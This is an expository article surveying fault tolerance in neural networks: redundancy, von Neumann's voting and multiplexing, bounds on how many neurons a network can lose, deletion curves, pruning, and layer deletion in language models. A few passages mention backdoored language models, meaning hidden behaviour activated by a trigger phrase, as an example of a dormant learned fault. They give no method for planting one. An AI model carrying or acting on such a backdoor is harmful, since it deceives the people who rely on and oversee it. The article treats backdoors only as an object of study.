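# Removing or isolating faulty parts of large neural networks

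## What counts as a faulty part and what redundancy offers

A neural network spreads one computation over a large number of simple, similar parts. Each part contributes little, so engineers and researchers often assume that they can remove a damaged or misbehaving part and the rest will keep working. This assumption relies on redundancy, meaning that the network has more parts than its task needs. Computer engineers have used redundancy since the 1940s to build reliable machines from unreliable components. That approach only partly applies to large neural networks, because their unwanted behaviour may come from training even when every component works.

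### A lost chip

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model, has 671 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A model this large does not fit on one chip, so operators divide it among dozens or hundreds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviveMoE*, ran it on 80 of Huawei's Ascend chips and simulated the loss of one. In many systems that run such models for users, according to *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026), a single chip failure brings down the whole job, and the system discards every unfinished answer and restarts. In Li and colleagues' test, a restart took 83.1 seconds, while resuming without the lost chip took 10.2 seconds. But the chip held a piece of the model, and how its loss affects the answers depends on which piece.

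The smallest relevant part is the unit, usually one artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each output from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output of unit j is y_j = φ(Σ w_ji · y_i), where y_i is the output of unit i, w_ji is the weight on the connection from i to j, and φ is the function. A module is a larger part that engineers can address as a whole.

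DeepSeek V3 is a transformer, like most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a set of attention heads brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the token's list, which researchers call the residual stream. Because the outputs are added, removing a module takes its term out of the sum, but everything that earlier layers added still reaches the later ones.

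In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek V3, most layers have many small feedforward networks, called experts, instead of a single large one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. When a chip fails, the experts it holds are lost. If other chips hold copies, the system stops sending tokens to the lost ones. If not, the operator can either load the lost experts from disk onto a chip that was doing other work, which is slow, or run the model without them. To run without them, Li and colleagues set the router's score for each missing expert to minus infinity, so that the next-best expert takes its place. When they removed the 1/32 of experts that each test used most, the average score over ten tests fell from 0.683 to 0.681.

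*Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues against leaving experts out, because a service that cannot reach an expert no longer runs the intended model. Its system resumes only when every expert is on at least one working chip. The two teams disagree about the standard for acceptable service, not about a measurement. Li and colleagues accept a service that scores about as well as before, while Sun and colleagues require it to run the same model. Whether a part is dispensable therefore depends on which standard the operator has promised to meet.

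### Kinds of fault

Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people often use interchangeably. A failure occurs when users receive incorrect service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. In the case above, the dead chip is the fault and the missing expert outputs are the error. The failure would be a wrong answer to a user, which may never occur. A fault is dormant while it produces no error.

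A hardware fault lies in the chip or machine that computes part of the network. Its effect depends on what the broken part sends to the others. A dead unit sends nothing, and the units after it read a zero. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) calls this a crash. Each sum that used the dead unit loses the term w · y, where w is the connection's weight and y is the unit's normal output, so the immediate damage is exactly the unit's normal contribution.

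A unit can also stick at one value c regardless of input. Every sum it feeds is then off by w · (c − y), where w is the connection's weight and y is the output a healthy unit would give. If c is zero, this is the same as a dead unit. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, simulate a broken connection the same way, by setting its weight to zero. A unit stuck at any other value adds a constant offset, even on inputs for which a healthy unit would have been inactive. The error is still bounded as long as c lies within the unit's usual range.

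A part can also send arbitrary wrong values, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. A network's output is ultimately a sum, so one sufficiently large term can shift it by any amount. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui use this to prove that no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron unless something limits the values that its connections transmit. The practical counterpart is a chip that miscalculates without raising an alarm, usually called silent data corruption. Sun and colleagues exclude this fault from their scheme, which covers chips that stop.

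A part that goes silent is the easiest kind of faulty part to handle. The damage it can do is limited, and its silence reveals the fault. In Li and colleagues' system, each process sends out a regular signal, and recovery begins when one fails to arrive. A silent part also sends no bad values that need to be blocked, so the engineer only has to redirect its work. Silence can still do harm, though. As El Mhamdi and Guerraoui stress, some neurons' failures matter more than others, and an adversary who could choose which neurons to disable would pick those with the strongest connections.

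A learned fault is unwanted behaviour or knowledge that training has stored in the weights. For example, a language model may have learned a wrong drug dose from its training text. Every unit multiplies and adds correctly, no signal is lost, and a second copy of the model gives the same wrong dose. Training keeps whatever brings the model's output closer to the training text, including the wrong dose, so there may be no anomaly inside the network to detect. The behaviour is a fault only in relation to what people want from the model, so somebody has to judge whether it is one.

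The closest match in the engineering literature to a faulty part of a neural network is the development fault, which developers or their tools introduce before a system goes into use. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues write in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that such a fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it. Most development faults that remain in large, complex software are hard to reproduce because they depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. A language model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, fits this description well.

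Unlike with hardware faults, redundancy can also protect a learned fault. When a chip dies, the rest of the network has already learned to work with the healthy part, so any spare parts tend to preserve the wanted behaviour. A learned fault develops along with the rest of the network, so other parts may rely on it, and spare parts may carry the same faulty behaviour.

### Kinds of redundancy

Exact copies are the simplest kind of redundancy. Operators already copy some experts onto several chips, but mainly to share the load, so a rarely used expert may have no copy, as Li and colleagues point out. Copies help against hardware faults because two chips seldom break in the same way at the same moment. They do nothing against a learned fault, such as a wrong drug dose, because every copy of the model contains it. This is a common-mode fault, meaning one fault present in several supposedly redundant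 parts at once. Avižienis and colleagues write that in conventional machines, identical channels suffice for physical faults, but a repeatable design fault calls for channels designed and built separately. As early as 1834, Dionysius Lardner, writing about Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate computers (at the time, people who calculated for a living) do the same sum, preferably by different methods.

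Spare capacity is a looser form of redundancy. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui observe that a network with the minimum number of neurons for its task could not lose any of them, but that designers rarely build such a network because finding the minimum requires knowing the function that training is meant to discover. Designers therefore use more neurons than necessary. The network then approximates its target more closely than the user requires, so it can lose some neurons and still be accurate enough. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bounds specify exactly how much loss this margin allows. Not everyone accepts that large networks have such a margin. Kulakov and colleagues cite von Seelen and Mallot for the view that a network uses all its resources to trade accuracy against computing time. If they are right, every loss degrades performance, even when the test in use is too coarse to show it.

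A network with a distributed representation stores each item as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Losing one unit therefore degrades many items slightly but erases none. The drawback is that patterns can interfere with each other. When Kulakov and colleagues train a network on several patterns, the paths of activity overlap, and learning a new pattern can erase an old one. The overlap also makes it hard to delete a single item, because every unit that stores part of it also stores parts of other items.

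Degeneracy, a term from biology, means that different parts can do the same job in different ways. A rat can find its way by sight or by smell, so it can still navigate if it loses one of these senses. Because degenerate parts differ in structure, a flaw in one need not appear in the other. This gives them some protection that copies lack against common-mode faults. They are also harder to find than copies, because their structure doesn't show that they can replace each other.

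Designers add exact copies deliberately, but the other kinds of redundancy mostly arise during training without anyone specifying them. Avižienis and colleagues call this unintentional redundancy. They consider it difficult if not impossible to build a system without any, and they grant that it may stop an error just as planned redundancy does. Because it has no specification, an engineer cannot look up which losses it covers.

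### Bearing a fault, hiding it and removing it

Fault tolerance means that a system keeps its performance within a stated limit despite a stated set of faults. Graceful degradation is a weaker property, in which performance falls gradually as more parts fail. Kulakov and colleagues say that the literature uses its key terms inconsistently and that people commonly confuse fault tolerance with robustness to noisy inputs. They also warn that a network may perform well under a few faults and then degrade abruptly past some threshold. Adding up the effects of single faults does not predict the effect of several together.

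In Li and colleagues' results, the apparent damage from removing experts depended heavily on the test. As they removed more of the most-used experts, the average of ten scores fell from 0.683 to 0.663 with an eighth gone, 0.625 with a quarter gone and 0.542 with half gone. Over the same steps, the score on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.641 to 0.540, 0.318 and 0.111. The average understates the damage because most of the ten tests are multiple choice, where blind guessing already gets a fair share of the answers right. The choice of experts also mattered, since removing an evenly spaced half instead left the GSM8k score at 0.523.

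A system that tolerates a fault still contains it. Avižienis and colleagues use the term masking when redundancy routinely cancels out errors, whether or not they are detected. For example, three machines that vote on every result mask the errors of any one of them. Masking also hides the gradual loss of redundancy, so the first visible sign may be a fault that the system can no longer tolerate. Isolation goes further and stops the faulty part from affecting the others, while leaving it in place. In the DeepSeek case, the dead chip stays in its rack and the system treats it as unreachable. Excision removes the part permanently.

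The difference between masking a learned fault and excising it matters in practice. A filter that blocks a model's wrong drug doses before users see them masks the fault, but the wrong doses are still in the weights, and anyone who gets round the filter can reach them. Ablation often uses the same operation as excision but has a different purpose. A researcher who ablates a part switches it off, or replaces its output, to see what changes.

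### Where the expectation came from

The belief that networks survive piecemeal damage began with the study of brains. Karl Lashley's *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930) reports that psychologists by then broadly agreed that the nervous system would ultimately explain behaviour. Lashley, an American psychologist, spent decades trying to find where in it memories are stored by destroying parts of the cortex in rats and testing what they could still learn or remember. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes the two principles he arrived at. Equipotentiality is the apparent ability of an intact part to carry out functions lost when other parts are destroyed. Mass action means that the efficiency of a complex function falls in proportion to the extent of the injury, which is close to what engineers call graceful degradation.

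Lashley and Wiley report in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* that some abilities depend on a particular area of the brain, while others decline with the amount of tissue lost. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), Lashley concluded in 1950 that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex. Someone who takes the brain as a model should therefore expect a slow decline as parts of an area are lost and a sharp loss when the whole area is gone.

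Lashley's work on rats may have influenced neural networks through Donald Hebb, whose theory of learning by strengthened connections influenced later network models. Nadel and Maurer think Lashley contributed substantially to Hebb's ideas. In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled memory and perception with networks of simple units, presented graceful degradation as a natural advantage of such networks over conventional programs. As El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe it, the traditional claim is that precision declines gradually when neurons fail and that further learning makes up for the loss. Further learning doesn't help a system that has to keep working immediately after a failure.

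Experiments on artificial networks gave the claim mixed support. Among the earlier results that Kulakov and colleagues review, Mozer could remove units without harming performance, and Tai found that a Hopfield network, an early model of memory, could lose up to 40 per cent of its units. But Carter and Segee found networks that did not tolerate the loss of units, and Segee's further work found that tolerance depended on the training method and the network's starting state. On this evidence, a network degrades gracefully if its training happens to make it tolerant or if someone deliberately makes it so, and resemblance to a brain does not guarantee it.

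### The steps of the task

Anyone who wants to remove a faulty part from a network first needs to estimate how much loss the network can bear. For language models, a common measure is perplexity, which shows how badly the model predicts text. The estimate has to allow for the rare part that the whole network depends on, such as a super expert, one of a very few experts whose extreme outputs the rest of the model relies on.

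The next step is finding the faulty part. A dead chip is easy to locate, but locating a learned fault usually requires ablation, which self-repair can mislead. Later parts of the network can compensate for an ablated part immediately, without retraining, and make an important part seem unimportant. Once the part is found, engineers can remove it, but they must choose what the rest of the network receives in place of its output, and zero is only one option. They then have to check that the fault is gone and stays gone, because further training can bring back a removed behaviour or piece of knowledge, which researchers call relearning. Design comes last here, though it would come first in a new project. It means training the network from the start so that engineers can later remove parts without wrecking the rest.

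## How much redundancy a network needs in theory

Theory gives exact answers about how much loss simple machines can tolerate, and looser answers for trained networks. In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann studied machines made of simple on-off elements, which he treated as idealised neurons. He assumed that each element gives the wrong output with a fixed probability ε.

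Such errors accumulate. If an element stores a yes-or-no message by repeatedly passing it back to itself, the message is still right after s steps with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. When ε is 0.01, this probability is about 0.57 after 100 steps, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Voting with unreliable parts

Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of the machine and take the majority answer. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability p and that the copies fail independently. All three are wrong with probability p³, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p). The vote fails in both cases, so its failure rate is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, which is about 34 times lower than a single copy's failure rate. For p = 0.5, the vote fails as often as a single copy, and for p between 0.5 and 1 it fails more often.

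The element that counts the votes can also fail, with probability ε. The failure rate then becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³), so the result can't be more reliable than the last element. A long computation needs many rounds of voting, and the errors left by one round enter the next. Von Neumann showed that if ε is below 1/6 and the error rate starts below one half, the rate settles at a level that is about 0.1 when ε = 0.08. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards one half however low it was at the start, and the output ends up unrelated to the input.

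Even the limit of 1/6 is optimistic, because it holds only if the three inputs to every element would agree in the absence of errors. Elements that carry out logic receive different messages, and one wrong input may be enough to make the output wrong. The error rate can then rise from p to as much as ε + 3p in a single step, and voting has to bring it back down. As a result, von Neumann's construction worked only for ε below 0.0073. To keep the final error at 2 per cent, he needed elements that fail no more than 0.41 per cent of the time. The number of elements also roughly triples with every step in the longest chain, so a chain of 20 steps needs about 3.5 billion, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

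His alternative, multiplexing, avoids the repeated tripling by carrying each message on a bundle of N lines. In the version he analysed most fully, a bundle means yes if at least 93 per cent of its lines are on and no if at most 7 per cent are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each logical step runs N times in parallel, once per line. When a step combines two bundles that both contain wrong lines, the output may have about as many wrong lines as the two together, so a restoring stage has to follow. In its simplest form, this stage shuffles the lines, groups them in threes and takes a majority vote in each group. The same voting formula gives the new share of wrong lines, so 21.2 per cent falls to 11.6 per cent.

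Adding lines to a bundle doesn't change how often each element fails, but it keeps the share of wrong lines closer to its average. If each element's probability of failure, ε, is small enough, the designer can make a malfunction of the whole bundle as unlikely as desired by increasing the number of lines, N.

The shuffle is meant to keep the errors independent. Lines that branch from the same element carry the same mistake, so a vote among them cannot correct it. Von Neumann acknowledged that real failures probably depend on each other and on the state of the machine, but his calculations assumed they were independent. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

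### Copying units in a trained network

Each unit in a trained network adds up its weighted inputs, so healthy contributions can outweigh a faulty one without separate voters. For example, a unit might have an output between 0 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and feed a decision with margin 1, meaning that the decision may change if the sum shifts by 1 or more. Losing the unit when its output is 1 shifts the sum by 3, which exceeds the margin.

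Replacing the unit with r copies, each with the same incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 3/r, doesn't change what the undamaged network computes. Losing one copy then shifts the sum by at most 3/r. With three copies the shift can reach 1, which is the margin, but with four it is at most 0.75, so four copies suffice. They also suffice if one copy sticks at any value between 0 and 1, because its output is then wrong by at most 1.

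Splitting the unit further doesn't change the share of copies that the decision can spare. It is always just under a third. Whether more copies help therefore depends on how often they fail:

| Copies | Chance of too large a shift if each copy fails with probability 0.1 | The same if each copy fails with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.0005 | 0.82 |

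These figures are for a fully active unit whose copies fail independently. As with von Neumann's votes, redundancy improves reliability below a certain failure rate and reduces it above that rate.

No number of copies is enough if a faulty copy can send an arbitrarily large value. With r copies, a faulty one that sends v instead of the correct output y shifts the sum by (3/r)(v − y). Since y is at most 1, any v of r/3 + 1 or more makes this shift at least as large as the margin. A thousand copies reduce each outgoing weight to 0.003, but a single output of 335 still overturns the decision. If every output must lie between −10 and 10, the largest shift is 33/r, and 34 copies are enough.

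Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, used this kind of replication to build fault-tolerant networks. They copied the hidden units, which lie between input and output, so that the weighted sums would overcome permanent stuck-at faults. They proved that a network with less than triple redundancy cannot tolerate every possible single fault, whatever its layout or task. Two copies may be too few, for example, when a unit sends +1 or −1 and the decision depends on the sign of the sum. If one copy sticks at the wrong value, the sum is zero and there is no decision. With three copies, the two healthy ones still give the sum the correct sign.

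In practice, Phatak and Koren usually needed much more redundancy than this minimum to achieve complete tolerance. They concluded that for most networks the best way to achieve it was to triplicate the whole network and take a majority vote. Partial tolerance required far less redundancy. Their networks withstood many single faults without any added units, and the first set of copies brought the largest improvement.

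Copying every unit is also wasteful if some units matter much more than others. Kulakov and colleagues describe a method by Chiu and colleagues that ranks units by relevance, removes the least relevant and duplicates the most relevant. The resulting network is smaller and more fault-tolerant, at least when the ranking is right.

Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, injected errors into trained networks of several sizes to test whether retraining a damaged network makes copies unnecessary. Some errors disappear without any repair, because the output of Piuri's units follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and a unit on the flat part of the curve hardly reacts to a disturbance. By his formula, if an error lowers a unit's summed input by 1, its output changes by about 0.46 when the correct input is 0 but by less than 0.01 when it is 6.

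Even so, single errors had a substantial effect on the results. Piuri then retrained the faulty networks on the original inputs. This reduced the damage, but the remaining damage was generally too large to ignore. He concluded that networks are not inherently fault tolerant and that learning alone can't make them so. But his standard was complete masking, and some of the retrained networks might have satisfied a user who accepts slightly worse answers. His experiments also provide little evidence about models with billions of weights, whose measured tolerance the next section covers.

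Piuri objected to spreading each unit's work over many others because this required more neurons than any hardware could hold. He preferred to find the critical parts of a design and add redundancy only there.

### Bounds on the number of lost neurons

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui calculate how many neurons a network can lose without retraining, whatever the method that trained it. Let E be the largest error that the user accepts and e the largest error of the undamaged network. In a network with one hidden layer, where each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, losing a neuron changes the result by at most its outgoing weight. If w is the largest such weight, losing n neurons adds an error of at most n · w. The network therefore tolerates any n losses as long as

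n ≤ (E − e) / w.

If an undamaged network has an error of 0.04 and a largest weight of 0.01, and the user accepts an error of 0.1, the network can lose any six neurons. This number does not depend directly on the size of the layer. Extra neurons help only if they make the network more accurate or allow smaller weights. A single neuron with a weight of 0.1 would reduce the guaranteed number to zero, even if losing almost any other neuron had no noticeable effect.

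The bound is tight, meaning no higher number would be safe for every network it applies to. In the worst case, the lost neurons have the largest weights and are all fully active, and losing them pushes the result further in the direction it was already wrong. Random losses are usually much less harmful.

Depth weakens the guarantee. A fault in an early layer disturbs every neuron in the next, and in the worst case all these disturbances add up. A later layer with N healthy neurons can multiply the error by up to N · w · K, where w is the largest weight coming into the layer and K is the steepest slope of the activation function. With 1,000 neurons, a largest weight of 0.01 and a slope of 0.25, the factor is 2.5. Ten such layers could multiply the error by about 9,500. In a real network, many positive and negative disturbances would cancel, so a bound this large is of little use for predicting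 the damage.

The calculation gives certainty without exhaustive testing. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to lose ten neurons out of a thousand, and each could have its worst effect on a different input. Computing the bound requires only the network's layout, its weights and the slope. The bound also applies to delays, because a neuron can proceed without its slowest inputs and count them as zero, as long as their number stays within the limit.

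El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that a network can tolerate more faults if its weights are smaller or its activation functions have gentler slopes. But smaller weights require more neurons to reach the same sum, and a gentler slope makes each neuron worse at telling inputs apart, so training may take longer. For neurons that send arbitrary values, the same formula applies, with 1 replaced by the largest value a neuron can transmit.

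### Codes in place of copies

On-off signals are easier to repair than continuous ones because a vote among copies can restore the exact value. If each of N copies of a continuous signal has independent random noise with standard deviation σ, their average still has noise of σ/√N, so reducing the noise tenfold takes a hundred copies. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an error-correcting code, which represents each value so that it can still be identified from a damaged version. The paper adapts its code from grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves.

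The code represents a number by its position within several repeating cycles. With cycles of length 3, 5 and 7, the number 8 is two steps into the first cycle, three into the second and one into the third. Each position fits many numbers, but only one whole number from 0 to 104 fits all three. If the network uses only the numbers from 0 to 9, only 10 of the 105 combinations of positions are valid, and the unused combinations provide the redundancy needed to correct errors.

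To decode, the network scores every permitted number by how closely it matches the noisy positions, and picks the one with the highest score. The right number's average score grows in proportion to the number of cycles, M, while the random fluctuations grow only in proportion to √M, so the right number stands out once there are enough cycles. For a given noise level, the number of cycles needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of error. Reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about twice as many cycles.

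A proof of fault tolerance must also allow for noise in the neurons that do the decoding. Zlokapa and colleagues place a decoding stage after each step of the computation and add noise to every neuron, including the decoders. They prove that noisy neurons can do the work of N perfect logic gates if the noise and the failure rate of connections both stay below fixed thresholds. The number of neurons needed grows as N log(N/δ), far more slowly than in von Neumann's repeated triplication. To handle failed connections, they put the code inside an older scheme by Evans and Pippenger, which tolerates two-input gates that fail up to about 9 per cent of the time.

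Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that with ten cycles, each repeated 3,000 times, a gate can tolerate noise of about 1.4 and the failure of about 70 per cent of connections. Their figures for biological neurons are noise of 0.5 and a 50 per cent failure rate, which would make real neurons good enough for reliable computation, though each encoded value takes about 30,000 noisy signals. They acknowledge that without experiments it is uncertain whether the brain computes this way. They also had to design their network around the code, and their proof gives no reason to expect that ordinary training would produce such a network.

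### Learning to be tolerant

To get a fault-tolerant network from ordinary training, a designer could include the faults in the training goal. Wu, Wang and Grama (2024) study how many examples this takes in *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*. The learner knows which faults may occur and looks for the network that makes the fewest mistakes when they do. It succeeds if, with high probability, the network it chooses performs nearly as well under faults as the best network of its kind.

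If the faults are random, the learner needs essentially no more examples than in ordinary learning. Each candidate network then has a fixed average performance over its possible faults, and Wu and colleagues show that estimating these averages is no harder than estimating the performance of undamaged networks.

Adversarial faults are different because an opponent sees each input and picks the most harmful fault for it. Wu and colleagues construct a class of very simple models, each of which answers yes to exactly one input. The opponent can turn any model into one of B others, so each model is vulnerable on B inputs. The correct answer is always no, and the test inputs come from a set of 2B of the 3B possible inputs. One model is vulnerable only on the inputs outside this set, so it makes no mistakes. To find it, the learner has to work out which inputs are in the set, and B examples are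 too few for that. The number of examples must therefore grow in proportion to the number of possible faults, even for models this simple.

Deleted connections are easier to handle, even though a network with m connections has 2^m possible sets of deletions. For a single neuron, setting a weight to zero has the same effect as setting the matching input to zero, so Wu and colleagues can treat damaged networks as healthy ones that receive altered inputs. They extend this argument through the layers to show that the number of training examples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network. For L layers of N neurons each, one term of the polynomial is L²N⁴, which alone is 10¹⁴ for ten layers of 1,000 neurons. The result therefore proves that learning is possible in principle but does not give a practical number of training examples.

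The proof for deletions covers neurons that output only 0 or 1, and Wu and colleagues leave other kinds to later work. They also compare the chosen network only with the best one available. If every available network collapses under the faults, the learner can succeed by this standard with a network that collapses.

### Whether large trained models meet the assumptions

Large models violate the assumption of independent failures most clearly, because one chip computes many units and they all stop when it fails. Suppose that three copies each fail with probability 0.01, as in the voting example, but that a tenth of this risk comes from a shared cause, such as a common power supply. The vote then fails with a probability of about 0.0012 instead of 0.0003, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.001. Operators can reduce the shared risk by placing copies on separate machines. El Mhamdi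 and Guerraoui also assume that neurons fail independently, but their bound covers the worst possible set of losses, so it still holds when neurons fail together, as long as the total stays within the limit.

Exact copies of a network share any learned fault, so a vote among them makes the resulting errors exactly as often as one copy does. Separately trained models may do better, depending on how closely their errors are correlated. Zlokapa and colleagues assume random noise that is separate for each neuron, an assumption that fits analogue circuits better than the digital chips that run today's language models.

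Bounded outputs are also rare in current models. Many use functions such as the rectified linear unit, which passes on any positive sum unchanged and so has no upper limit. The number format's own limit is far too high to help. In a common 16-bit format called bfloat16, flipping a single bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Piuri had already warned that many proposals for tolerant networks assume small errors, which digital hardware doesn't guarantee. Transformers rescale each token's list of numbers before most modules read it, which limits the values a module receives. But if one entry is enormous, the rescaling shrinks all the others to almost zero, and the module still loses their information. A designer who wants El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's guarantee has to add explicit limits on what each part can send.

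The last assumption is that the designer knows how often faults occur, or at least which ones are possible. This is reasonable for hardware, since operators can count failed chips and estimate a rate. A learned fault such as a backdoor has no comparable rate, because whether it appears depends on the input. Wu and colleagues' adversarial setting comes closest to this situation, but their learner needs a description of the possible faults before training, which nobody can write for an undiscovered backdoor.

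## How much loss trained networks bear and which parts they cannot lose

Worst-case bounds are too loose to predict how a large trained network will respond to a typical loss of parts, so researchers usually measure tolerance directly. They delete some parts without retraining, test the network, delete more and test again. The results depend heavily on which parts they delete first and on the kind of test.

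### Deletion curves

A deletion curve plots performance against the fraction of parts deleted. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, give a complete procedure for drawing one. They trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 31, so the count returns to 0 after 30. They then deleted from 0 to 80 per cent of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, in steps of 10 percentage points, by setting the neurons' outgoing weights to zero. For each fraction, they made 20 random selections of neurons and measured accuracy on sums that were not in the training data.

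Deletion tolerance is the area under this curve, divided by the width of the tested range:

T = (1/0.8) · ∫ A(f) df, from f = 0 to f = 0.8,

where A(f) is the accuracy after the loss of a fraction f. A network that stays perfect throughout has a tolerance of 1. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the range, the tolerance is 0.5. But it is also 0.5 if the network works perfectly up to a loss of 40 per cent and then fails completely, so the number alone doesn't show whether degradation is graceful.

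Averaging over random selections can also hide large differences between trials. Suppose that a network has perfect accuracy with one particular neuron in a layer and zero accuracy without it, and that the layer's other neurons have no effect. Deleting a random 30 per cent of the layer removes that neuron in 30 per cent of trials, so accuracy is 0 in those trials and 1 in the rest, and the average is 0.7. For any fraction f the average is 1 − f, which gives a smooth curve and a tolerance of 0.6, although no single trial has an accuracy between 0 and 1.

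Deleting the most important parts first exposes such a weakness. Sager and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One removed neurons in order, starting with those with the largest outgoing weights. The other, a greedy search, tested every remaining neuron at each step and deleted the one whose removal lowered accuracy most. They compared ordinary training with a variant that gives every neuron a learning signal of the same size, which spreads the work more evenly.

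| Measure | Ordinary training | Evened-out training |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, random deletion | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Tolerance, largest weights first | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 0.5 | 23 | 61 |
| Neurons removed, least damaging first, with accuracy still at least 0.9 | 191 | 160 |

After ordinary training, removing 23 well-chosen neurons, or 9 per cent of the layer, is enough to bring accuracy below one half. The true minimum may be lower, because a greedy search removes one neuron at a time and can miss a pair whose joint removal ruins accuracy even though losing either one alone does no harm.

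### Pruning and spare capacity

Engineers prune a network, deleting its least important parts first, to make it smaller and cheaper. In the last row of the table, networks that fail after losing 23 neurons in the worst order can lose 191 in a good order and still get 90% of sums right.

Much of this spare capacity consists of idle neurons. Sager and colleagues estimate how many neurons a layer uses with the formula (Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j², where a_j is the overall size of neuron j's outgoing weights. If 100 neurons have equal weights and the rest have none, the formula gives 100. The estimate for the ordinary networks was about 154 of 256 neurons, and about 84 neurons had outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average size. In a language model with 30 million parameters, 24 per cent or about 1 per cent of neurons were nearly unused, depending on how training shrank the weights.

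Idle neurons can't take over from a lost neuron without further training, so a layer may have many of them and still be fragile. They do help the network learn something new. The ordinary networks learned subtraction in 640 passes through the training data, while the evened-out networks took 1,540, slightly more than a network starting from scratch. When Sager and colleagues removed the idle neurons from the ordinary networks beforehand, those networks needed about 1,200.

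Engineers can often prune a network much further if they retrain it between deletions. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) removed the weakest connections from two small networks that recognise handwritten characters, retraining after each of 5,000 steps. The networks could lose up to 98 per cent of their connections with minimal loss of accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when about 1 per cent remained. Pesce and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a critical temperature, though two small networks are weak evidence for a universal law.

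Performance fell rapidly without the retraining, so the 98 per cent figure shows how few connections the task requires but greatly overstates how many a working network could suddenly lose. The choice of connections matters even with retraining. A random selection of the same size could not learn the task at all, while a rewired version that kept each unit's number of connections could learn it, though less well than the original network.

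Deletion tests can also miss redundancy. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained "student" networks, some smaller and some larger than a fixed-size "teacher" network, to imitate the teacher. They then counted how many independent directions of change in the student's weights affected its behaviour. A single direction may adjust every weight slightly. While the student was smaller than the teacher, each added neuron brought 21 parameters and about 10.8 directions that affected behaviour. Once the student was larger than the teacher, each added neuron brought only about 1.7 such directions.

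Three standard pruning methods did not find this redundancy, and the number of parameters they had to keep continued to grow with the student's size. Matveev and colleagues conclude that the redundancy lies in combinations of weights and that no single weight or neuron is superfluous. An engineer cannot cut out such a combination as a separate part. In their other experiment, on handwritten digits, the number of directions that mattered kept rising with the network's size without levelling off.

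### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that language models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, without retraining, after one whole layer at a time was deleted or neighbouring layers were swapped. They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. When they deleted a layer, the residual stream passed straight from the layer before to the layer after. Models with more layers were more robust.

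Most of this robustness is in the middle layers. Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, was catastrophic, and the model spread its predictions over very many tokens. Belrose and colleagues had shown in 2023, by ablating layers, that the first ones are important. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers did similar damage. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so their exact order seems to matter little.

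Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream explains the tolerance. Information can pass through a layer or skip it, so a model with 24 layers contains 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible routes from input to output. Deleting one layer closes the half of the routes that use it and leaves the other half open. Lad and colleagues suggest that training builds many fairly short routes that work like a group of voters. (Later layers may also compensate for a missing one.)

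The first layer lies on exactly as many routes as any other, so the number of routes can't be the whole explanation. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into numbers. Without it, every later layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, and Lad and colleagues offer two possible reasons. GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and its layers have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

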